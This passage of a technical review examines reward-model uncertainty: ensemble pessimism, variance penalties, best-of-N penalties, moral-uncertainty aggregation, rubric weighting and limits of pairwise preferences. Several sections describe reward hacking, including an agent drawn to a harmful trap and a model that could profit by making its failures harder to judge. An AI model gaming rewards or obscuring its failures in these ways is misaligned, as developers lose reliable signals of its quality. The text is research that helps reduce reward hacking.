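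Thomas Coste and colleagues had earlier proposed three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. All three follow from the pessimistic formula. As β grows, the adversary stays closer to *p*, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the term with the lowest reward dominates the average, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. When the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula gives the variance rule with the multiple set at 1/(2β), whereas Coste and colleagues left the multiple for the developer to tune.

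Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −3. The mean score is 1, the minimum is −3 and the variance is 4.

| β | Exact pessimistic value | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With β at 1, the adversary raises the probability of a score of −3 from 20 per cent to 97 per cent. The bell-curve formula is less pessimistic than the exact one here because it doesn't account for how lopsided the scores are. With β below 0.5, the bell-curve formula gives a value lower than any of the ten models' scores, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low.

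Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve formula as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent with five models. To estimate the variance, they divide the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of models. In the example, this would give a variance of 4.44 and, with β at 1, an effective reward of −1.22.

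Their formula seems to remove the need to tune the penalty only because it uses β for two limits: how far the language model may move from the reference model in training, and how wrong the reward distribution might be in the adversary's problem. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two limits needn't be equal and that they tie them together for simplicity. A developer who trusts the reward model very little but wants a large change in behaviour would have to set them separately.

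### How the penalty depends on units and zeros

The effective reward is a single number, so it has the same limitation as the canteen assistant's two 9s. With β at 1, the disputed response has the same effective reward as one that all ten models score at −1.42, but only the disputed response's reward should rise if a careful check shows that the two low scores were mistakes. A developer who wants to update the rewards therefore has to keep the distributions as well.

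The reduction also depends on the unit of reward, because multiplying every reward by *c* multiplies the mean by *c* but the variance by *c*². Suppose β is 10 and the disputed response is compared with one to which all ten models give 0.5. The disputed response scores higher under the bell-curve formula, 0.8 to 0.5. If the developer multiplies all the rewards by 10 with β still at 10, it scores lower, −10 to 5. Without a variance penalty, the change of unit wouldn't affect which response scored higher.

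Multiplying β by 10 as well would restore the original ranking. But the unit of a Bradley-Terry reward is only a convention, so a developer can't tell from the rewards alone what β should be. Two reward models that describe the same values in different units can lead to different choices at the same β.

When the uncertainty is about a value, the variance also grows with the square of importance. In the canteen, sparing the shrimp is worth 100 with probability 0.09 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 9 and its variance is 819. Pleasing the diners is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is also 9 but its variance is only 9. With β at 100, the exact pessimistic values are 5.9 for the shrimp and 9.0 for the diners, so a pessimistic assistant pleases the diners. The optimistic values are 14.4 and 9.0, so an optimistic assistant spares the shrimp.

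Even that result depends on describing the shrimp's welfare as a benefit of the shrimp-free menu. The assistant could instead give the shrimp-free menu a reward of zero and count the suffering as a harm of the diners' favourite menu, worth −100 with probability 0.09. The mean rewards still tie, but the pessimistic value of the harm is −14.4. This brings the diners' favourite menu to about −5.4, which is below zero, so the pessimistic assistant now chooses the shrimp-free menu.

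The two descriptions differ only by a constant within each possible state of the world. If shrimp count, for example, both menus lose 100. Comparing the menus cannot reveal this constant, and it cancels out of any difference in expected reward, but it changes which menu a pessimistic rule selects. A developer can remove the ambiguity by measuring every reward relative to a fixed alternative, such as the reference model's response. A pessimistic rule then favours that alternative when the others are uncertain, so the developer needs a reason to think it is safe.

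### Experiments with pessimism

The early evidence came from ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions soon afterwards, but warned that the members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes. Hahami and colleagues explain these rules but report no new experiments.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested pessimism in best-of-*N* selection, where a language model writes *N* answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As *N* grows, the reward model has more good answers to choose from but also more that it overrates, so accuracy often rises at first and then falls.

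Their penalty measures how unusual an answer is. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's ordinary answers to school maths problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on new problems from the same maths collection (GSM8K), on harder maths (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of *N*, then at *N* = 512.

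| Task | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on the school problems without needing a precise setting. In a separate run, accuracy with 512 answers rose from 71.2 per cent with no penalty to 80.2 and 81.0 per cent at the two best mixtures of reward and penalty. The choice of what the small network predicted mattered more than the mixture. When it learned to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9 per cent. A more powerful predictor did not help either, because it could also reproduce the reward model's activity on unusual answers and so failed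 to flag them.

These results are good evidence for avoiding unusual answers but weaker evidence for using reward distributions, because the penalty isn't the variance of a reward and worked better without any reward on the two harder tasks. In one example, a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unusual because it ignored the required format. If so, a wrong answer in the right format might have kept its high rank.

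*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* tests whether a system must use its uncertainty or whether estimating it is enough. In the simplest experiment, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid for up to 40 steps. A goal gives a reward of 10, and a trap gives 4 each time the agent enters it, although the true objective counts the trap as a harm. The spread among five value estimates measures ignorance, and the spread among three simulated annotators measures disagreement. The agent divides the estimated value of each action by 1 plus a weighted sum of the two spreads.

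| Version of the agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimates | 16.2 |
| Ignorance estimated but not used | 14.8 |
| Both spreads estimated but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount for disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for ignorance only | 4 |
| Discount for both | about 0 |

Estimating the spreads made little difference when the agent still chose the action with the highest average value, as one would expect. The improvement came from the discount. But the simulation made the trap easy to identify from disagreement, because one annotator judged it accurately, one found it mildly attractive and one rated it erratically. The size of the effect in larger grids is also unclear. For the ten-by-ten grid, the paper gives the discounting agent's trap visits over the last 100 episodes as 10 in one place and 274 in another, although both figures are far below those for the comparison agents.

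Dividing by uncertainty can make a bad action look better. If an action's estimated value is −10 and the divisor is 2, the score rises to −5. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem. The paper's guarantees for division cover only positive values. A reward learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so a developer who wanted to divide would first have to decide which responses count as positive.

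### Shared errors, calibration and caution

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. Suppose all ten reward models have learned to score longer answers higher, and all ten give a long, wrong answer a score of 2. The variance is zero, and the mean, the minimum and the exact formula all give 2. Members trained on the same comparisons from the same starting model are especially likely to share such errors. Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members too alike.

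One remedy is to add a signal from outside the ensemble. In the grid experiment, adding the annotators' disagreement to the discount reduced trap visits from 4 to almost none. Yu and colleagues' penalty can also flag an unusual answer that every member of the ensemble would overrate. But neither signal would reveal a mistake that annotators agree on and that appears in ordinary answers. If every annotator dismissed the suffering of shrimp, an ensemble would learn to give it almost no weight, and further comparisons would shrink the ensemble's spread whether or not the annotators were right.

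The size of the spread has to be right too. Hahami and colleagues note that calibration is essential when the penalty is σ²/(2β), because underestimating the variance by half also halves the penalty. A developer who tunes the multiple by hand can compensate, as long as the variance is too small by the same factor everywhere. Hahami and colleagues also blame poor calibration on the usual training data, which record a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same win. They suggest asking an AI judge for a probability and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

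Training can improve a reward model's calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measures the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and its accuracy in grading responses as bad, normal or good. The gap was 26.7 per cent for an untrained language model, 10.6 per cent after training on comparisons, and 5.2 per cent after training with some responses labelled by grade. Even with better calibration, the researchers still rank responses by the mean grade. Using the most probable grade instead caused many ties and reduced performance by 8.7 to 17.5 per cent.

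Good calibration on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good calibration after optimisation, when the language model produces different responses. Liu and colleagues describe valid uncertainty estimates for rewards as a largely open problem, partly because developers choose new comparisons based on earlier results and collect them from a varied group of people. For now, a better reward model may help more than a better method for estimating its uncertainty. In its comparison, *RewardUQ* found that the model's size and starting point had the largest effects on accuracy and calibration, and that most earlier projects would have done better starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

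Pessimism can also make a system too cautious. The discounting agent in the grid avoided the trap, but it settled on the goal only around episode 400 of 500. Its average true return at the end was still negative, at −4.0, though the ordinary agent's was −19.8. Yu and colleagues respond to this worry by pointing out that their penalty applies to individual answers, whereas earlier methods held the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original and lost good answers along with bad ones. On the school problems, their best accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher with the penalty than without it. But correct answers in school maths look ordinary. A penalty on unusual responses would do more harm where the best response is unusual, such as a new proof or an unpopular but correct moral argument.

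Developers can partly avoid that drawback if the system can still learn. They can use a large spread to decide which comparisons to collect next, and a bonus for uncertainty, as in the optimistic formula, makes a language model more likely to try responses whose rewards are uncertain. An uncertain response can therefore warrant a high priority for testing and a low effective reward until the results arrive.

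## Separate weights and confidences for separate values

A reward distribution can show that a system is unsure about a response, but not which value the doubt concerns. If the canteen assistant's scores for the shrimp-free menu vary widely, it may doubt that shrimp suffering counts, or that the diners will like the food. Some designers therefore build the reward from named parts, each with its own importance and confidence. Philosophers worked out the basic arithmetic, and found most of its problems, while asking what people should do when unsure which moral theory is right.

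### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option. Each moral theory gives every option a choiceworthiness, and a person has some credence in each theory. To maximise expected choiceworthiness is to pick the option with the highest credence-weighted average. In the notation of *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025), the expected choiceworthiness of option *A* is

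$$EC(A)=\sum_{i}P(T_i)\,c_{T_i}(A)$$

where $P(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$ and $c_{T_i}(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of *A* according to that theory. The credences add up to 1 because the theories are rivals. The canteen assistant's two confidences needn't, since both of its values could be correct.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that the answer then depends on how people count theories. Suppose Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, on which she should kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30 per cent. The theory that forbids killing is now the most likely one, though she has learned nothing that bears on the choice. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't change, because two credences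 of 30 per cent count as much as one of 60.

Following the favourite theory also rules out compromises. In another of their cases, Susan can give all of a drug to a human patient, give all of it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She is 50% confident that chimpanzee welfare matters. Giving the human all of it is extremely wrong if chimpanzee welfare matters, giving the chimpanzee all of it is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and splitting it is slightly wrong either way. If "extremely wrong" is −100 and "slightly wrong" is −5, giving all of it to either patient has an expected choiceworthiness of −50 and splitting it has one of −5, so Susan should split the drug even though she is certain that this is wrong.

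### Comparing what is at stake

The numbers −100 and −5 can be compared only if the two views about chimpanzees share a unit. A theory's choiceworthiness, like a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, has an arbitrary zero and unit. The zero doesn't affect the choice. But if one theory's unit is made a million times smaller, its numbers become a million times larger and will determine almost every choice.

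MacAskill and colleagues answer that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness, independent of any theory. Two theories that differ only in that one has numbers *k* times larger are still different theories, and a person can have a different credence in each. Suppose a woman who used to give her family's welfare more weight than that of strangers decides that everyone counts equally. She might raise strangers to the level of her family, or lower her family to the level of strangers. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that her reasons for the change should decide which version she mostly believes. If it struck her as arbitrary whom she happens to be close to, she should favor the version that raises strangers. If she was drawn to the simplicity of treating everyone alike, she should favor the version that lowers her family.

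This explains what a comparison between theories means, but people still have to make the comparison by intuition. It also gives importance a probability distribution of its own. The canteen assistant's 0.09 might combine a 0.06 chance that shrimp suffering has a weight of 50 and a 0.03 chance that it has a weight of 200. The total is still 9 and the average weight is still 100, but the weight of 200 contributes 6 of the 9 with a third of the probability.

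Versions with very high stakes can determine the choice by themselves. If the assistant also gave a 0.001 probability to a weight of 1,000,000, that possibility alone would add 1,000 to the value of sparing the shrimp, over a hundred times the value of pleasing the diners. *Accounting for Context* (2026) defines a fanatical outcome as one in which a theory with low credence has an outsized effect.

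In an extreme case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which rates the lie at +9.99, and 1 per cent in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity, as it would be for any credence above zero in the second theory. MacAskill and colleagues point out that Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, so both options come out at minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them.

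Their main reply is that doubts about facts raise the same problem. Someone might give a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, and whatever solves that problem will probably solve Doug's. They add that the infinity depends on how one compares the theories. Doug's calculation assumes that the theories agree about how good it is to save a life. If the theories agree instead about how bad it is to lie, saving lives matters infinitely more to the utilitarian than to the absolutist, and Doug should lie even if he gives that version of utilitarianism much less credence than absolutism.

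The first reply is fair, but it leaves a designer without a solution. Keeping confidence and importance separate at least makes the problem visible. A developer who sees a confidence of 0.001 next to an importance of 1,000,000 can ask where the million came from, but would have no reason to question their product, 1,000, if only that were shown.

### Reinforcement learning with several moral theories

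Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, used expected choiceworthiness as a reward. The reward is $\sum_i C_iW_i$, where $C_i$ is the credence in theory *i* and $W_i$ is the choiceworthiness that theory gives to each step. Any standard reinforcement learning method can train an agent on it. They doubted that utilitarianism and rule-based ethics measure choiceworthiness in the same unit, so they also designed two voting methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence but not on the scale of its choiceworthiness values.

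In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The system multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. Variance voting leaves no room for tactics. It computes the total score $Q_i(s,a)$ that theory *i* expects from action *a* in situation *s*, subtracts the average over actions $\mu_i(s)$, and divides by the theory's typical spread $\sigma_i$. Multiplying by the credences and adding up gives each action a total, and the agent takes the action with the highest one:

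$$\text{total}(a)=\sum_i \frac{C_i}{\sigma_i}\,\big[Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big]$$

They tested both methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can divert the trolley towards two people or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. With five people in the group, the options' ratings under each theory are as follows.

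| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology (rules against causing harm) | −4 | −1 | 0 |

At equal credences, the averages are −2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so diverting the trolley has the highest expected choiceworthiness. The two theories' ratings are equally spread out, so variance voting gives the same result if this is the only situation the agent faces. Nash voting almost never led to the compromise, because the agent for the theory with more credence used its whole budget to vote for that theory's top-rated option and won. In a single dilemma, the result of Nash voting also didn't depend on how many lives were at stake.

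Variance voting has a different flaw, in that an option no theory favours can change the result. Suppose the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten. Utilitarianism rates these −1 and −10, and deontology −1 and 0. With 0.6 credence in utilitarianism, diverting wins by 1.2 to 0.8. Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" button, which utilitarianism rates at −300 and deontology at −10. Both theories rank it last, but it widens the spread of utilitarianism's ratings so much that, after normalisation, the difference between its ratings of the other two options is tiny. Doing nothing now wins by about 0.09 to 0.04. Expected choiceworthiness would favour diverting with or without the button.

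Both voting methods prevent a theory from dominating merely because its numbers are large, but they do so by discarding comparisons of importance between theories. In a straight choice between the two canteen menus, the shrimp would get a vote of 0.09 and the diners 0.9, whether shrimp suffering had a weight of 100 or 100 million.

Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises the deeper objection that methods which avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that every theory with any credence rates as worse than the opposite choices. In the doomsday case, for example, the agent that does nothing loses 9 according to utilitarianism and gains 1 according to deontology. Suppose it then faces a second dilemma with the two theories' numbers swapped. If it computes the spreads separately for each dilemma, it follows utilitarianism this time, gaining 1 according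 to utilitarianism and losing 9 according to deontology. Both theories therefore rate the pair of choices 8 worse than the reverse. Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's spread over all the situations the agent meets, which prevents the problem here but makes the votes depend on which situations those are.

Their design does keep one advantage of separate parts, because a designer who changes their mind about a theory can enter a new credence without retraining the agent. They show how to make this possible by training the agent under many different credences. They leave open how an agent could revise its own credences from experience.

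### Rubrics as weighted sums

Rubrics apply similar arithmetic to everyday qualities of a response, such as accuracy and tone. For each criterion *i*, an AI judge estimates the probability $p_i$ that the response meets it. The usual score is a weighted sum, with negative weights for faults:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}$$

The weight represents the criterion's importance. The probability measures confidence that the response meets the criterion, not confidence that the criterion is worth meeting. A complete score would need three numbers per criterion. For the canteen, these might be a 0.09 probability that shrimp suffering counts, a weight of 100 if it does, and a 0.8 probability that the menu contains no shrimp, since the cook may use shrimp paste. Their product is 7.2. Rubrics usually have no field for the first number, so a designer who doubts a criterion can only lower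 its weight.

A plain weighted sum also treats criteria as unrelated. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that some criteria should count only if others hold. A response shouldn't earn full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only to responses that give medical advice. Their method, GEAR, links such criteria in a graph, which they draw up once for each question, and lowers a criterion's probability when the criteria it depends on are unlikely to hold:

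$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Pa(*i*) is the set of criteria that *i* depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of *i*'s probability that remains if *j* fails. Lv and colleagues set this share at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition without which the criterion doesn't apply. The formula is exact when a criterion depends on only one other, but may be an approximation otherwise. The reward is the same weighted sum as before, with $\hat q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

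Suppose accuracy and use of evidence each have a weight of 5, and the judge assigns a response probabilities of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for evidence. The score before any adjustment is 0.6. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the probability for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40, and the score falls to 0.35. Both weights stay at 5, so GEAR keeps importance separate from confidence.

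Lv and colleagues trained two small language models with this reward and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 with GEAR, 66.4 with the plain sum, and 64.0 with a rule that dropped a criterion completely when its prerequisite failed. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other model. The all-or-nothing rule ignores the judge's uncertainty about the prerequisite, so a single wrong judgement can cancel credit the response deserved.

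### When reliability sets the weight

Other designs use confidence to decide how much a criterion counts. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from rubrics with equally weighted criteria and a judge that answers only yes or no. In its example, an anxious user asks how to handle an interview, and the judge compares a warm, practical answer with one that is correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, so the curt answer wins by four criteria to three.

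Pan and colleagues look for unreliable judgements by asking the judge about each criterion in six wordings. They compare the results with about 2,000 judgements whose correct answers they know. For each known judgement, they measure the distance between the share of yes votes and the correct answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They measure a new judgement's distance the same way, treating its majority answer as correct. Its raw weight, called a conformal *p*-value, is roughly the share of known judgements whose distance is at least as large. A unanimous judgement always gets a raw weight of 1. If a tenth of the known judgements were off by a third or more, a four-to-two judgement would get 0.1. They divide the raw weights by their sum to get the final weights.

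This design gives each criterion a single weight based only on reliability, so it does not represent importance separately. In their prompt for generating rubrics, Pan and colleagues ask for criteria without weights. Suppose one of five criteria is that a medical answer recognises an emergency. If the judge splits four to two on that criterion and is unanimous on the others, the emergency criterion's share of the score falls from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

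The formula can also reward vagueness. Suppose a response meets the other four criteria. If the judge finds that the response misses the emergency under all six wordings, it scores 0.8. If the judge finds this under only four of the six, the majority answer is still a failure, but the criterion now has so little weight that the response scores 0.98. Treating the votes as a one-third probability of success and keeping the weights equal would give 0.87. A language model in training could therefore gain by making its failures harder to judge. Multiplying each raw weight by an importance would protect major criteria better, but an unclear failure would still lower the score too little.

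Pan and colleagues tested their weighting method with three judges on five sets of response pairs. In all 15 combinations, it agreed with human preferences more often than equal weighting did, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Using the new weights to train an 8-billion-parameter language model raised its win rate on difficult prompts from 61.9 to 76.5 per cent. But in one comparison, the choice of criteria mattered much more than the weighting. With equal weights, one judge was right on 78.0 per cent of pairs with human-checked rubrics and 50.1 per cent with AI-written ones, and the new weights raised the second figure only to 51.5 per cent. Overall accuracy figures also don't show whether important criteria lost influence. Pan and colleagues prove that a correct judgement rarely gets a very low weight, but they don't prove that a wrong one gets a very low weight. Their proof also assumes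 that new judgements resemble the known ones, and training may make them differ.

Confidence can also set the weight of a whole judge. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI judges that each read the entire rubric and rate each response from 1 to 5. Its method, RaRE, uses the probabilities a judge gives to the five ratings to compute the mean and variance of that judge's rating, then weights the mean by 1/(1 + variance). If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other gives 1 and 5 a 50% probability each, their weights are 1 and 0.2, and the combined rating is 3.83. A separate rule drops a response from the training update if the judges' ratings differ by more than a set amount, about 1.2 points in the medical experiments. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, for a small language model trained in different ways.

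| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.257 |
| Worst single judge | 0.296 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Two judges, confidence weighting only | 0.330 |
| Two judges, dropping disputed responses only | 0.295 |
| Two judges, both methods | 0.364 |

Confidence weighting alone did slightly worse than the best single judge. Combining it with dropping disputed responses did better, and its 95 per cent interval doesn't overlap the best single judge's. But the intervals come from resampling test results, so they probably understate how much scores would vary between training runs. The result was also sensitive to small changes. On part of the test, weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's. On a set of difficult science questions, RaRE's lead of 0.412 to 0.406 was not statistically significant.

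Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the dropping rule could exclude a response in which only one judge noticed a safety problem, so the language model would learn nothing from that response. The confidences apply to judges' overall ratings, so we can't tell from them which criterion caused the doubt.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Even explicit weights may not determine how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose score is the log-odds that they answer yes. It defines a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the difference in average score between responses that meet the criterion and those that don't. The criterion's real influence is $w_k\Delta_k$. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and a gain of 5, and formatting has a weight of 1 and a gain of 20, formatting has more influence, by 20 to 15. For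 one small judge, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, the judge ranked fewer groups of responses entirely correctly. The share fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. A small gain often means the judge can barely tell success from failure, so dividing by it magnifies the judge's errors along with the useful signal.

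Fan and colleagues propose clipping extreme scores. For each group of responses, they find a typical low score and a typical high score, and move any score outside that range to the nearer end. This limits how much one overconfident judgement can change the total. They apply any importance weights after clipping, so a developer can set them separately. With clipping, the share of correctly ranked groups rose to 77.2 per cent on one dataset and 16.1 per cent on the other. Training a small model with the clipped scores as the reward raised its writing score from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 for unclipped scores.

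They also report that official importance weights are unreliable. Compared with equal weights, these lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. This is weak evidence against using importance weights, because the tests defined the "correct" ranking by the number of criteria each response met. Weights that favour important criteria will sometimes produce a different ranking, which may be the better one.

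### Who sets the weights

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected, though a survey would measure only how popular a theory is. *Accounting for Context* also counts a theory as minor if it has either low credence or few supporters, and it lets credences depend on context. If a system gives utilitarianism more credence in a hospital than in a courtroom, the number probably measures how relevant the theory is in each setting, since the theory is equally likely to be true in both.

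Developers can also learn weights from people's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides the task in two. A grounding function describes what each value means in practice by measuring how well an outcome serves it. A value system then gives each person's weights for those values. Two drivers might agree on which route is safer but differ on how much safety matters compared with speed. The researchers tested the approach on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations between values made the drivers' weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices which of the two they care about. The weights measure only importance, and there is no separate number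 for a driver's doubt about whether a value is worth pursuing.

However developers obtain the weights, they can easily count something twice. A designer who doubts that shrimp suffering matters might write a weight of 9 instead of 100. If the system then multiplies this by its confidence of 0.09, the result is 0.81, which counts the doubt twice. Overlapping criteria cause a similar error. If a rubric gives accuracy and style a weight of 5 each, accuracy determines half the score. If the rubric also lists "contains no false statements" with a weight of 5, accuracy in effect determines two-thirds. Credences in moral theories must add up to 1, so splitting a theory in two doesn't increase its influence, but rubric weights have no such limit. GEAR's links don't remove the duplication, because they reduce the credit for a criterion only when another one fails, and a response that meets both still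 earns credit for both.

Weights may also be valid only in the setting they were chosen for. Developers often write a new rubric for each question and divide the score by that rubric's total, so a weight of 5 can make up half of one score and a tenth of another. A criterion therefore doesn't necessarily matter more than one in another rubric just because its weight is higher. The canteen assistant's weight of 100 is also specific to its setting, because it reflects how many shrimp that canteen serves. If a developer copied the assistant's numbers to a café that serves a tenth as many, the 0.09 would still be right, but the 100 would be ten times too high.

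## What pairwise comparisons reveal about importance

Developers can learn weights from people's choices only if importance affects those choices in a recoverable way. Most reward models are trained only on records of which of two replies an annotator preferred. Critics argue that these records show how reliably people pick one reply over another, not how much the difference matters. Defenders answer that people choose more reliably when the difference is larger, so reliability can serve as a measure of importance.

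### Reward gaps as log-odds

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward gap gives the log-odds of the preference:

$$r(x,a)-r(x,b)=\log\frac{P(a\succ b\mid x)}{1-P(a\succ b\mid x)}$$

Suppose many annotators judge two pairs of replies. The replies in one pair differ only by a spelling mistake, and 99 per cent of annotators prefer the reply without it. In the other pair, one reply recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. A fifth of the annotators notice this and choose the safe reply. The rest see no difference and split evenly, so 60 per cent prefer the safe reply. The table shows the results for β = 1, assuming the reference model is equally likely to produce either reply in each pair.

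| Fault | Annotators who prefer the better reply | Reward gap | Training multiplies the odds of the better reply by | Faulty replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling slip | 99% | 4.6 | 99 | 1% |
| Dangerous dose | 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 40% |

Training therefore treats how consistently people chose as a measure of importance, so the spelling slip counts eleven times as much as the dangerous dose. Lowering β to 0.1 would cut the dangerous replies to 1.7 per cent, but it would also strengthen the effect of every mistake in the reward model.

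The problem arises even when annotators notice the error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an obvious spelling error with dangerously wrong medical advice. If nearly everyone picks the better reply in both cases, the two gaps in learned reward are about equal, even though the spelling error is trivial and the medical advice could kill someone.

The same gaps can even arise without a human judge. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study datasets in which the preferred and rejected replies to a prompt come from two independent sources. A developer can build one by taking the preferred replies from a good generator and the rejected ones from a bad generator. The Bradley-Terry reward is then

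$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the good and bad generators produce the reply. Suppose the good generator makes the spelling slip 1 per cent of the time and the bad one 50 per cent. The good generator recommends the dangerous dose 40 per cent of the time and the bad one 50 per cent. The reward gaps are again 4.6 and 0.41. Here they measure how well each fault tells the two generators apart.

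### Scale and noise

The unit of reward is arbitrary because the standard formula fixes the size of the choice noise. If *T* is that size, the general version is

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{T}\right)$$

Doubling both the rewards and *T* leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, while doubling *T* alone has the same effect as halving every reward gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that people label correctly 90 per cent of the time, but only 75 per cent of the time with twice the noise. Comparisons therefore reveal the ratio of the gap to the noise, and developers get a reward from this ratio by setting *T* to 1.

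This is harmless if *T* is the same for every pair, because then only the common unit of the rewards is unknown. But if *T* varies, the fitted gaps can have the wrong relative sizes. The dangerous dose might have a gap of 0.41 with noise of 1, or a gap of 46 with noise of 113. Both give a 60 per cent preference for the safe reply, but in the second case the dose matters ten times as much as the spelling slip. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would measure the 60 per cent more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations.

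Noise probably varies. Liu and colleagues point out that one annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Consistency also differs between people, even on simple tasks. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known. As the gap grew, the log-odds of a correct choice rose six times as fast for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. This was a test of perception, so it doesn't show how much noise varies when people judge medical advice.

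Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a reply doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a strong rating could mean either a large gap between the replies or a gap that is large relative to the noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests such ratings on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. For pairs with at least three judgements, it holds back one annotator's judgement and keeps the cases in which the others agree on the better reply. It tests whether stronger ratings from the others predict that the remaining annotator will agree with them. The results support using the ratings, but they don't show which kind of gap the ratings measure, since either would make the remaining annotator more likely to agree.

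### When everyone agrees

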